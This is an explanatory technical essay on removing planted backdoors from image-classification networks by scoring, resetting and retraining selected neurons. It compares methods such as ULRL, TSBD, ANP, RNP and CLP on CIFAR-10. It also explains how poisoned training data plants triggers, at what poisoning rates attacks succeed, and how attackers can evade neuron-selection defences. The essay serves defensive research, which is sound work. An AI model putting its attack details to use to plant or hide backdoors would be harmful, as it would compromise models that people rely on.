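# Removing backdoors from neural networks by resetting and retraining selected neurons

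## Backdoors, and what it means to remove one

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. On all other input, the model works as its owner expects. The term comes from computer security, where a backdoor is hidden code that lets an intruder in with a secret password. In a neural network, the planted behaviour comes from the same large collection of numbers, the weights, that produces its ordinary behaviour, rather than from a separate piece of code.

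The standard example of a backdoor comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). They trained a detector of US traffic signs on data in which some stop signs had a Post-it-sized sticker and were labelled as speed-limit signs. The detector handled ordinary signs about as well as one trained on clean data, but it classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. People who outsource training or download a finished model normally check it on ordinary test images, which don't reveal the backdoor.

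### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

A convenient example, because several repair methods start from it, is the running case that Min, Pham and Sun (2024), in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*, use to explain their method. The model is a PreAct-ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. The data is CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. The attack is Blended, which Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, introduced. The attacker picks a pattern $k$, here a picture of Hello Kitty, and mixes it into an image $x$:

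$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, each pixel is one fifth cartoon and four fifths original. The attacker blends the cartoon into 10% of the training images and relabels them all as class 0, the airplanes. Class 0 is the target class, the label the attacker wants the network to give images that contain the trigger.

The attacker needs to do nothing more. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how far the network's predictions are from the labels. Most of the 5,000 poisoned images show no airplane, and the cartoon is the only thing they all share, so responding to it is by far the easiest way for the network to predict their "airplane" labels.

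Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and here it is 93.47%. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% for the same architecture trained without poison, so the backdoored model misclassifies about 18 more images per 10,000. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images from outside the target class that the model assigns to the target class. The ASR leaves out real airplanes because a model without the backdoor should also label them "airplane". Here the ASR is 99.92%, meaning the model classifies all but about seven of the 9,000 triggered test images as airplanes.

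(These baselines need some care. Elsewhere in the same paper, Min, Pham and Sun list an ASR of 89.13% for what appears to be the same model, and their worked example starts from a test accuracy of 88.76%. The 93.47% and 99.92% also appear in Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. In fact the two papers' baselines match to the second decimal for all eight attacks they share on CIFAR-10, so both groups probably used the ready-made backdoored models that BackdoorBench distributes.)

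An attack can work with much less than 10% of the training data poisoned. When Min, Pham and Sun repeated the Blended attack with 1% poisoned, the ASR was still 94.88%, and with 0.1%, or 50 images, it was 56.11%. Chen and colleagues needed only about 50 poisoned samples among about 600,000 face photographs to raise the ASR of a face-recognition system above 90%.

### The attacks that recur

Researchers test repairs against a fairly stable set of attacks, most of which differ in what the trigger looks like:

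- BadNets stamps a small fixed patch on the image. In the CIFAR-10 experiments it is a 3-by-3 checkerboard in the bottom right corner.
- Blended mixes a faint picture into the whole image, as above.
- LF (low frequency), from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021), adds a smooth pattern, optimised so that it leaves none of the high-frequency traces by which a detector might spot a trigger.
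- SSBA, from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020), uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each image as invisible noise, so that every image carries its own trigger.
- SIG, from *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), lays a faint sinusoidal stripe pattern over training images without changing their labels.
- Input-Aware, from *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), trains a generator that makes a different trigger for each image, and trains the classifier to ignore a trigger made for some other image.
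- WaNet, from *WaNet* (2021), bends the image very slightly instead of adding anything to it.
- Blind, from Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, tampers with the code that computes the loss. The attacker sees neither the training data nor the finished model.

The first five need only access to the training data. Input-Aware, WaNet and Blind also interfere with the training process.

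SIG doesn't change labels, so the attacker can poison only images that already belong to the target class, which here is airplanes. Airplanes make up 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so poisoning 10% of the set leaves no clean airplane images. This probably explains why the SIG model's clean accuracy is only 84.48%, about nine points below an unpoisoned network's.

### What the defender has to work with

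The defender in this literature has a trained model that she suspects contains a backdoor. She can read and change every weight, but she had no control over the original training. She also has a small set of trusted examples, called the clean set. It was 1% of the training data in the main experiments of Min, Pham and Sun (500 images for CIFAR-10) and 5% in those of Lin and colleagues. The other standard assumptions, listed in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), are that the clean set is too small to train a new model from scratch and that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

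The defender therefore cannot measure the ASR. Researchers can measure the ASRs in their papers because they planted the triggers themselves and can apply them to test images. A real defender can measure only clean accuracy, so she can't try several settings and keep the one that removes the backdoor. Papers do not always account for this. Min, Pham and Sun report that their method leaves an ASR of 22.83% for the Blind attack on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, and that a higher learning rate removes it. But a defender who cannot measure the ASR has no reason to raise the learning rate.

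### Two tasks in one set of weights

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. In PreAct-ResNet18, a long stack of such layers, the feature extractor $\phi(\theta; x)$ with weights $\theta$, turns an image $x$ into 512 numbers, or features. A final linear layer, the classifier layer with weights $w$, turns these features into ten scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. The classifier layer has one neuron per class, each with 512 weights and a bias.

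Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, proposed thinking of training on poisoned data as learning two tasks at once. Min, Pham and Sun write this view as a loss with two terms, one over the clean data $D_c$ and one over the poisoned data $D_b$:

$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_c}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(w_c;\phi(\theta_c;x)),\,y\big)}_{\text{clean task}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_b}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(w_b;\phi(\theta_b;x)),\,y\big)}_{\text{backdoor task}}$$

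Here $f$ is the classifier layer and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss. The subscripts $c$ and $b$ mark the weights that serve each task, with $\theta = \theta_c \cup \theta_b$ and $w = w_c \cup w_b$, and the two groups may overlap. This split is only notation, since ordinary training updates all the weights together and nobody, including the attacker, knows which weights serve which task.

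There is decent evidence that the tasks differ. Li and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. For six of the nine, the loss on poisoned examples had fallen almost to zero after two passes through the data, while the loss on clean examples was still falling slowly. In a traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was present. When they multiplied those neurons' incoming weights by 20 and retrained the network for Swedish signs, its accuracy on triggered signs was 45.1%, compared with 61.6% without the multiplication. Accuracy on clean signs fell less, from 74.9% to 68.3%.

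Findings like this stand behind the definition that Min, Pham and Sun give. A network has a backdoor if and only if it contains a set of neurons $S$ that meets three conditions:

- whenever the neurons in $S$ are active enough, the network predicts the target label (effectiveness);
- some trigger $\delta$, applied to a clean input, activates $S$ (feasibility);
- $S$ has fewer than $\epsilon_S$ members, and the trigger is smaller than a threshold $\epsilon_\delta$ (shortcut-ness).

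This definition locates the backdoor in the network, which gives a repair something to act on, but it is loose. Raising the class-0 output neuron far enough makes any classifier, clean or not, predict class 0, so the effectiveness condition excludes nothing in the classifier layer. Only the other two conditions can exclude anything there, and their thresholds have no stated values. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that backdoors resemble universal adversarial perturbations, which are single patterns that fool an untampered model on many inputs. With a generous $\epsilon_\delta$, a clean network could therefore qualify as backdoored. The definition also assumes that the mechanism is compact. It would not cover a backdoor spread thinly over thousands of neurons, and a method that resets only a few neurons might not remove one.

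Removal is hard because the two groups of weights overlap, so the defender cannot delete $\theta_b$ and $w_b$ without reducing clean accuracy. When Lin and colleagues set suspect weights in the Blended model to zero until the ASR reached zero, clean accuracy dropped from 93.47% to 82.72%. Ordinary training on clean images then raised accuracy to 91.40%, but the ASR also rose to 6.39%.

Keeping the existing weights and training them only on clean images can leave the backdoor in place. The defender's loss contains only the clean term, and clean images don't contain the trigger. A backdoor that is inactive on those images adds almost nothing to the loss, so reducing the loss does little to remove the backdoor.

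The two tasks seem to be more entangled when less of the training data is poisoned. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, plotted the features of Blended models in two dimensions. At 10% poisoning the triggered images formed a separate cluster, while at 1% they were mixed in with genuine images of the target class. Such plots distort distances, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the pattern holds, the running example, with 10% poisoning, is one of the easier cases.

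### What counts as removal

When people say that a method "removes" a backdoor, they may mean that the attack success rate (ASR) is low, that the network has kept its accuracy on clean inputs, or that the backdoor's mechanism inside the network is gone. A repair can achieve any one of these without the others.

A low ASR is the weakest form of success for a repair. A network that put every image in the same non-target class would have an ASR of zero. If the target class is airplane, a repair that damages the airplane output neuron will make the network predict "airplane" less often, with or without the trigger, and this alone will lower the ASR. A low ASR does not mean that triggered images get the right label, so Wu and colleagues also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. On CIFAR-10, across many pairs of attack and defence, robust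 accuracy rose about as much as the ASR fell, but on data sets with 100 or 200 classes it often did not.

Measuring clean accuracy catches the crudest of these failures. Losing the airplane class altogether would lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about ten points. The repair by Min, Pham and Sun avoids such a loss, bringing the running model to an ASR of 0.54% with clean accuracy still at 91.83%. How good a clean accuracy looks also depends on the baseline. Their repair raises the SIG model's accuracy by 3.60 points to 88.08%, which is still more than five points below that of an unpoisoned network.

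A low ASR and high clean accuracy don't establish that the backdoor's mechanism is gone. Suppose the feature extractor still detects the cartoon, and the repair has only changed the classifier layer so that this feature no longer raises the airplane score. The ASR is then near zero and clean accuracy is fine, but most of the mechanism is intact, and a small change to the weights might reconnect it. Min, Pham and Sun evaluate their method only by clean accuracy and ASR, so we can't tell from their main results whether it removes the mechanism or only disconnects it. Distinguishing the two requires other tests, such as briefly retraining the repaired model on a few triggered examples to see how fast the behaviour returns.

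### Find, reset, retrain

Repairs that target the backdoor's mechanism directly follow the same basic steps. The defender first looks for suspicious neurons, those most likely to carry the backdoor, typically by deliberately raising the network's loss on clean images and noting which weights change most. She then resets those neurons by overwriting their weights with random values or zeros. Because this also harms performance on the clean task, she retrains the network on the clean set, usually with a penalty meant to keep the backdoor from returning.

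Methods differ mostly in how much of the network they overwrite. ULRL (UnLearn and ReLearn), the method of Min, Pham and Sun, changes only the classifier layer, where it resets at most two neurons. In the running case, it resets 1,026 parameters and then trains for 20 passes over 500 clean images. FST (Feature Shift Tuning), from Min, Qin and colleagues, resets the whole classifier layer without searching for suspect neurons. TSBD (Two-Stage Backdoor Defense), from Lin and colleagues, zeroes selected weights in many layers, including layers in the feature extractor. On the Blended model, using a larger clean set of 2,500 images, TSBD reaches 91.61% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 2.61%.

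## Finding the neurons that carry the backdoor

With the trigger in hand, finding suspicious neurons would be simple. The defender would run each test image through the network with and without the trigger and note which neurons respond differently. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call this difference the trigger-activated change. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, with activation $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ and a function $\delta$ that adds the trigger to an image, it is

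$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\|_2$$

The formula uses a norm because a "neuron" outside the classifier layer is a filter, or channel, that slides over the image and produces a map of activations rather than one number.

A real defender doesn't have the trigger, so they can't compute this score. Researchers use it to check scores that need only clean images or only the weights. ULRL and TSBD both compute their scores from clean unlearning.

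### Clean unlearning, step by step

Ordinary training lowers the loss, and clean unlearning raises it on purpose. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, used it to expose backdoor neurons before either ULRL or TSBD existed. The defender saves the original weights, then takes small batches from the clean set and moves every weight in the direction that increases the loss, a procedure called gradient ascent:

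$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \kappa\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L},\qquad w \leftarrow w + \kappa\,\nabla_w \mathcal{L}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the step size. She continues until accuracy on the clean set falls to 20% in ULRL, or to 10% in TSBD, which is chance level with ten classes. She then records how far each neuron's weights have moved and restores the saved weights, because the unlearning is only for diagnosis.

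The stopping rule matters because the loss has no upper limit. When Li and colleagues extended unlearning from ten passes to fifteen, the later repair removed no more of the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy far more on four of five attacks.

TSBD scores a neuron by its neuron weight change, the L1 distance between its weights before and after unlearning:

$$\mathrm{NWC}^{(l)}_k=\sum_{i}\big|\theta^{(l)}_{ki,\text{unlearned}}-\theta^{(l)}_{ki,\text{original}}\big|$$

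The sum runs over all the weights of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. A neuron with more weights tends to get a larger sum, so scores are fairly comparable only within a layer. By default, TSBD treats the top 15% of neurons as suspicious.

ULRL also unlearns the whole network, but it then looks only at the classifier layer. Let $\Delta_i$ be the size of the weight change in output neuron $i$. (The published pseudocode does not say how to combine the changes in a neuron's 512 weights into this one number.) ULRL computes how far each $\Delta_i$ lies from the median, and marks the neuron if that deviation is large compared with the typical one:

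$$d_i=\big|\Delta_i-\mathrm{median}(\Delta)\big|,\qquad \text{mark } i \text{ if } d_i>3.5\times\mathrm{median}(d)$$

The median of the $d_i$ is the median absolute deviation (MAD). If more than two neurons pass, ULRL keeps the two with the largest deviations.

Min and colleagues prefer the MAD to the standard deviation because a few extreme values inflate the standard deviation. With ten output neurons, a cut-off at 3.5 standard deviations would never mark any of them, because no value in a set of ten can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean.

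In the Blended model used as the running example, unlearning takes two passes over the 500 clean images. The first pass lowers test accuracy from 88.76% to 27.98%, and the second lowers it to 4.18%. Neuron 0 then scores 23.20 and neuron 6 scores 12.43, both well above the threshold of 3.5, so ULRL marks both. Neuron 0 is the output for airplanes, the attacker's target class, while neuron 6 is the output for frogs, a class not involved in this attack.

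### Why clean images should expose backdoor weights

Min and colleagues argue that raising the loss on clean images can expose a backdoor, even though none of the images contains the trigger, because the backdoor gives the network an easy way to misclassify them. If the backdoor's target class is "airplane" and a clean image shows a truck, gradient ascent raises the loss by strengthening the weights that already lead to "airplane". If the image shows an airplane, gradient ascent can raise the loss by changing the same weights in the opposite direction.

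The derivative of the loss makes this more concrete for the classifier layer. Let $p_j$ be the probability that the network gives to class $j$. One step of ascent on an image $x$ with label $y$ changes the weights of output neuron $j$ by

$$\kappa\,\big(p_j-\mathbf{1}[j=y]\big)\,\phi(\theta;x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[j=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The neuron of a wrong class therefore moves in proportion to the probability that the class already has. Once clean images start drifting towards "airplane", each step pushes neuron 0 further in the same direction and the drift speeds up. By the end, neuron 0 has received pushes from images of nine classes, while most other neurons have moved mainly because of images of their own class.

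This may also explain neuron 6. A network that labelled every image an airplane would score 10%, because it would get the airplanes right. The unlearned model scored 4.18%, so it must have mislabelled most of the airplanes too, perhaps as "frog", though this is a guess.

There is good evidence that the unlearned network drifts towards the target class. Li and colleagues guessed that the target was the class this network predicted for clean images, and they were right 100% of the time on each of ten attacks. Neural Cleanse, an older method that reconstructs a candidate trigger for every class, was right 15% of the time on SIG and never on an attack called FC. But all ten attacks targeted class 0, so a general bias towards class 0 would have produced the same result.

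An experiment by Wu and Wang (2021) in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* makes such a bias unlikely. They raised the loss on clean images in a more restricted way, by scaling each neuron's weights and bias term up or down by a limited fraction. Two backdoored networks then put most of their misclassified images in the target class, class 0. An unpoisoned network of the same design made fewer errors, and these tended to fall in another class, such as class 3.

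The unpoisoned network also shows a limit of ULRL's rule. Its errors leaned towards one class even though it had no backdoor, and the derivative above does not depend on there being one. An output neuron that moves unusually far is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. The rule is better at identifying the class the attacker chose when a network does have a backdoor.

TSBD depends on the argument also holding inside the feature extractor, where neurons don't correspond to classes. To test this, Lin and colleagues compared clean unlearning with poison unlearning, which raises the loss on triggered images until the backdoor stops working. A defender couldn't run poison unlearning, but it should change the backdoor's weights. In the last convolutional layer of four attacked models, the neurons that changed most in one procedure also tended to change most in the other.

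Poison unlearning lowered the high-scoring neurons' activations on triggered images, and clean unlearning raised them. Activations on clean images changed only slightly in either case. Neuron weight change doesn't depend on the direction of movement, which may explain why the same neurons score highly both times. Before any unlearning, the largest average activation in the measured layer was 1.71 in the backdoored network and 0.57 in a clean one.

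Some of this correlation would probably appear in any network. The gradient for a neuron's weights depends on how strong its inputs are and how much its output affects the prediction. The weights of influential neurons should therefore change a lot whichever images the defender uses. Lin and colleagues accept that the high-scoring neurons also contribute to clean accuracy.

Oddly, Li and colleagues interpret clean unlearning in the opposite way. In their view it erases the clean neurons and largely preserves the backdoor neurons, so the neurons that move least are the suspicious ones. They show feature maps of a BadNets model in which the response to the trigger survives unlearning while the response to the rest of the image fades. When they removed neurons on this basis, the ASR fell to 7.52% or less on five attacks, but clean accuracy ended between 11.82% and 40.5%. (They removed the neurons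 from the unlearned network, so much of that accuracy was already gone.)

The feature maps don't settle the disagreement, because a neuron keeps responding to the trigger whether its weights stay the same or grow. A backdoor can therefore survive unlearning even if its weights change a lot. The activation measurements by Lin and colleagues fit this explanation. The two groups agree that the backdoor survives clean unlearning, but they disagree about whether a surviving response shows that the weights haven't changed.

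### When a neuron is a class

ULRL locates the backdoor less precisely than the word "neuron" suggests. Each output neuron stands for one class, so marking neuron 0 only identifies "airplane" as the probable target class. It doesn't identify which filters in the feature extractor detect the Hello Kitty trigger.

The neurons that Min and colleagues report support this. ULRL marks neuron 0 in most of their attacks, all of which target class 0. The exception is the semantic attack, which has no artificial trigger and makes the network classify green cars as frogs. In that attack, ULRL marks neuron 6, the frog neuron.

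Identifying the target class is still useful. As a control, Min and colleagues reset randomly chosen output neurons instead and retrained as usual. In the Blended model, resetting two random neurons left an ASR of 57.78%, compared with 0.54% for the neurons that ULRL chose. For WaNet the figures were 45.57% and 0.06%. But for BadNets two random neurons did as well as ULRL's choice, with an ASR of 2.67% against 2.70%, although clean accuracy fell by 4.72 points rather than 2.36. Two random picks out of ten include the target neuron only one time in five, so either the BadNets picks happened to include it or the retraining, rather than the choice of neurons, was mainly responsible for removing the backdoor.

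The second neuron often adds little. On the BadNets model, ULRL gives identical results whether its limit is one neuron or two, so the rule probably marks only neuron 0. When a dataset has many classes, marking more of them can greatly reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Min and colleagues lowered the cut-off from 4 to 2 median absolute deviations, and the loss of clean accuracy rose from 1.39 to 10.72 points. The ASR was already near zero at the higher cut-off.

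ULRL fails to identify the target class for Blind, the attack that tampers with the loss computation, but it still reduces Blind's attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 from 99.94% to zero. Fine-pruning and FST also reduce it to zero, without trying to identify the target class. This backdoor seems to disappear under several kinds of retraining, so a low ASR after a repair is poor evidence that the defender picked the right neurons.

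Some attacks have no single target class. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the network label each image as the next class, so it labels an airplane as a car and a car as a bird. All ten output neurons are then targets, so few stand out to a rule that flags one or two unusual ones. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the MAD rule may fail when an attack affects every neuron in the last layer, and suggest resetting all of them.

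### Other ways to score a neuron

Several older scores do look inside the feature extractor, and each relies on a different idea of what makes a backdoor neuron unusual.

In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg look for neurons that are inactive on clean images. The defender measures the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer and removes the least active ones until accuracy on clean images drops noticeably. This fits the traffic-sign detector of Gu and colleagues, in which some neurons became active only when the trigger was present. In one traffic-sign attack, pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the attacker's success rate from 99% to 29%. Against an attacker who anticipated the pruning and prepared for it, the same defence reduced the rate from 90% to 37%.

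The measurements by Lin and colleagues also cast doubt on the premise that backdoor neurons respond weakly to clean images. In their backdoored model, the neurons that responded most strongly to triggered images tended to respond more strongly to clean images too. A search for the neurons least active on clean images would rank such neurons last.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), the method of Wu and Wang, looks for neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their weights. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron lies dormant on clean images, and a modest increase in its weights or bias can wake it up without the trigger. To find such neurons, they give each one a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 that scales its weights, and solve

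$$\min_{m}\;\alpha\,\mathcal{L}(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are all the network's weights and biases, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights or bias by that neuron's factor. Both losses use clean images. The left-hand term keeps the masked network accurate, and the right-hand term keeps it accurate even when an adversary perturbs every neuron by up to $\epsilon = 0.4$. Neurons whose mask falls below 0.2 count as suspicious. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 images are enough to fit the masks.

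If the perturbation is too strong, many ordinary neurons are sensitive to it too, and the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. When Wu and Wang used ten optimisation steps instead of one to find the worst perturbation for a Blended model, the method marked 296 neurons rather than 233, but the ASR after pruning rose from 0.46% to 31.34%. Even an unpoisoned network has some sensitive neurons.

Channel Lipschitzness based Pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues, needs no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. A trigger is usually a small change to an image, so a channel that reacts strongly to it should have a large constant. The exact value is hard to compute, but for a channel with weights $w_k^{(l)}$ there is an upper bound:

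$$\|F_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\;\le\;\|w_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\big(W^{(i)}\big)$$

The factor $\sigma(W^{(i)})$ is the most that the weights of layer $i$ can stretch an input. The product is the same for every channel in a layer, so the ranking within the layer depends only on each channel's own weights. CLP marks channels more than three standard deviations above their layer's mean. This takes 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor.

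Because CLP uses no data, it measures what a channel could react to rather than what it does react to. Its success also seems to depend heavily on the architecture. Zheng and colleagues report that CLP leaves an ASR of 1.90% for Blended on ResNet-18, but when Lin and colleagues ran it on the closely related PreAct-ResNet18, the ASR stayed at 99.74%. They suspect this is because CLP scores each convolution together with the normalisation layer after it, which does not suit every network.

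Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), the method of Li and colleagues, begins with clean unlearning but doesn't measure weight changes. It freezes the unlearned weights $\hat\theta$ and learns one multiplier per filter, again between 0 and 1, that restores as much accuracy on the clean set as possible:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,m\odot\hat\theta),\,y\big)$$

The defender treats the filters whose multipliers fall furthest as suspicious and removes them from the original network. Li and colleagues say these multipliers fall because the network repurposes its backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. There may be a simpler explanation. The unlearned network puts clean images in the target class, so turning down the filters that push them there is an easy way to lower the loss. Unlearning is essential under either explanation. Without it, the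 learned multipliers left the ASR above 90% on all five attacks Li and colleagues tried.

### Which ranking is closest to the truth

Lin and colleagues compared five neuron scores with trigger-activated change: fine-pruning's activations, CLP's Lipschitz bound, the masks from ANP and RNP, and neuron weight change. They took the top few percent of neurons by each score and measured how many were also in the same top percentage by trigger-activated change. Neuron weight change had the largest overlap at every percentage they tried.

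That ordering favours TSBD, but the overlap is far from complete. When 60% of the neurons are selected, the plotted overlaps reach only about 70% of the neurons that matter, while random selection would cover about 60%. A later paper, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), also concludes that unlearning-based methods find only a limited share of the neurons with high trigger-activated change. It proposes estimating that change directly, from the smallest shift in the network's internal features that makes it assign any clean input to a chosen class.

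Trigger-activated change is also an imperfect standard, because it measures whether a neuron responds to the trigger, not whether that response helps produce the target label. The Blended trigger changes every pixel, so many neurons will respond to it simply because the picture has changed, as they would in a clean network. A score could therefore miss these neurons without being any worse at finding the ones that carry the backdoor.

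A more practical test is to change only the score a repair method uses to rank neurons. Lin and colleagues did this with fine-pruning, replacing its activation score with neuron weight change. This lowered the ASR for most of the eight attacks, with little effect on clean accuracy. This is probably the best evidence that clean unlearning provides useful information about neurons inside the feature extractor, because only the ranking differed.

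### Where selection breaks down

All the scores except CLP's depend on the clean set, which can be too small for the defence to work. With only 50 or 100 CIFAR-10 images (0.1% or 0.2% of the training data), ULRL did not lower the ASR enough on attacks such as LF, SSBA and Input-Aware. It did much better with 250 images. Min and colleagues suspect that 50 or 100 images are too few to identify the right neuron. That is plausible, but ULRL also uses the same images to retrain the network, so we can't tell from the ASR alone which step failed.

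A larger clean set can make RNP perform worse. When Li and colleagues increased theirs from 1% to 10% of the training data, RNP's clean accuracy fell from nearly 90% to below 30% on some attacks. The drop was largest for Input-Aware and a clean-label attack. Li and colleagues think these attacks' triggers resemble ordinary image features, so more unlearning causes RNP to remove clean neurons by accident.

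Low poisoning rates are a more serious problem because the attacker chooses the rate. With 1% of the data poisoned by BadNets, RNP left an ASR of 5.29% and reduced clean accuracy from 92.67% to 84.8%, while ANP left an ASR of 75.8% and a clean accuracy of 59.42%. With 250 poisoned images, both methods removed the backdoor, but clean accuracy fell to 56.32% for RNP and 14.42% for ANP. TSBD is also less effective at 1% than at 5% or 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that at the lower rate, the backdoor neurons' weight changes are harder to distinguish from those of other neurons.

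ULRL does better, at least against Blended. After its repair, the ASR was 2.10% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 14.50% at 0.1%. This makes sense if ULRL mainly has to identify the target class, because the airplane neuron still corresponds to that class even if backdoor and clean features are hard to separate inside the network.

CLP also seems to work across poisoning rates. Zheng and colleagues tested rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, and the ASR after pruning never exceeded 10.04%. The rows of their results table appear to be in reverse order, since the row for 1% largely repeats the main results for 10%, but this doesn't change the maximum.

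The remaining difficulty is that some backdoors are spread over many neurons. RNP removed 28 neurons for Blended and 41 for BadNets, but 112 for LIRA, which optimises its trigger, and 155 for FC, which makes the features of poisoned images collide with those of clean ones. Against FC, ANP removed 199 neurons and still left an ASR of 74.75%.

The number of neurons a method marks is a poor guide to the size of a backdoor, however, because it depends at least as much on the method's threshold as on the attack. Li and colleagues needed to remove 42 neurons when they ran ANP on their own Blended model, while Wu and Wang removed 233 from theirs, and both ended with an ASR of about 0.5%. TSBD's default of 15% would be roughly 720 neurons in a network of that size.

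An attacker can also try to evade the selection step during training. Li and colleagues tested this by perturbing the neurons that RNP had identified and then fine-tuning the network on clean images. The resulting backdoor had an attack success rate of 73.36% before any repair. RNP reduced this to 18.09%, and ANP reduced it to 54.01%.

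## Overwriting the chosen weights

After identifying suspicious neurons, the defender must decide what to replace their weights with. Fine-pruning, ANP and RNP prune the neurons, switching them off permanently. Lin and colleagues point out that later fine-tuning does not update a pruned neuron, so the neuron cannot relearn the backdoor. It also cannot relearn its role in processing clean inputs, so other neurons have to take over that role.

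Pruning makes little sense in the classifier layer. Without neuron 0, the model in our running example could not recognise an airplane. ULRL and FST therefore replace and retrain the weights of output neurons, and TSBD does the same to weights deeper in the network.

### Zeroing selected weights

TSBD overwrites the chosen weights with zeros. A zero removes one input's effect on a neuron, whereas a random value would add noise that the later layers weren't trained to handle. Retraining can then change the zeros.

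TSBD zeroes only some of the selected neurons' weights, because these neurons also help to classify clean images. It pools the weights of all the selected neurons, ranks them by how far each moved during clean unlearning, and zeroes the top 70%. With 15% of neurons selected, that is about a tenth of the network's weights, or more if the selected neurons have more weights than average.

Lin and colleagues compared this scheme with two simpler ones. One zeroes every weight in the selected neurons, and the other zeroes the top 70% within each neuron separately. For each scheme they selected more and more neurons until the ASR first fell to 0.05% or less. They then recorded clean accuracy, before any retraining:

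| Attack | Before the reset | All weights | Top 70% within each neuron | Top 70% across all selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% | 69.53% | 68.20% | 80.94% |
| Blended | 93.47% | 76.13% | 64.20% | 82.72% |
| LF | 93.19% | 76.41% | 78.64% | 82.42% |
| SSBA | 92.88% | 74.55% | 75.43% | 83.10% |

Pooling does the least harm on all four attacks. Suppose the defender has selected two neurons with ten weights each, and unlearning moved every weight in the first neuron further than any in the second. Zeroing 70% of the weights within each neuron removes seven from both, which leaves three of the ten most suspicious weights in place. Pooling also zeroes fourteen weights, but these include all ten from the first neuron and only four from the second. Lin and colleagues give much the same explanation. Some neurons carry more of the backdoor than others, and a fixed share per neuron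 leaves the strongest ones partly intact. The defender then has to select more neurons to bring the ASR to zero, and each one lowers clean accuracy.

The advantage may be smaller after retraining, which lifts the pooled scheme's accuracy on BadNets to 90.72%. Lin and colleagues don't give retrained results for the other two schemes. They varied the share of selected neurons from 1% to 90% on BadNets and Blended, and the final accuracy and ASR changed little over a wide range. They think this is because retraining recovers so much. If so, a defender doesn't need to choose the zeroed weights very precisely.

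### Small random values for output neurons

ULRL replaces the weights of an output neuron with small random values. It takes their size from He initialisation, a standard way to set the starting weights of a new network, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived. They asked how large random weights should be if signals are to keep the same strength through many layers. Their networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. If each neuron in layer $l$ has $n_l$ inputs, the variance of the signal $y$ changes from one layer to the next as

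$$\mathrm{Var}[y_l]=\tfrac{1}{2}\,n_l\,\mathrm{Var}[w_l]\,\mathrm{Var}[y_{l-1}]$$

The factor of one half appears because ReLU discards half of a signal that is symmetric around zero. The variance stays constant if the weights have variance $2/n_l$, or a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n_l}$.

An output neuron in the running model has 512 inputs, so the formula gives $\sqrt{2/512}=0.0625$. ULRL draws each new weight uniformly between −0.0625 and 0.0625 and sets the bias to zero. Resetting neurons 0 and 6 overwrites $2\times(512+1)=1{,}026$ of roughly 11 million parameters, or less than 0.01% of the network.

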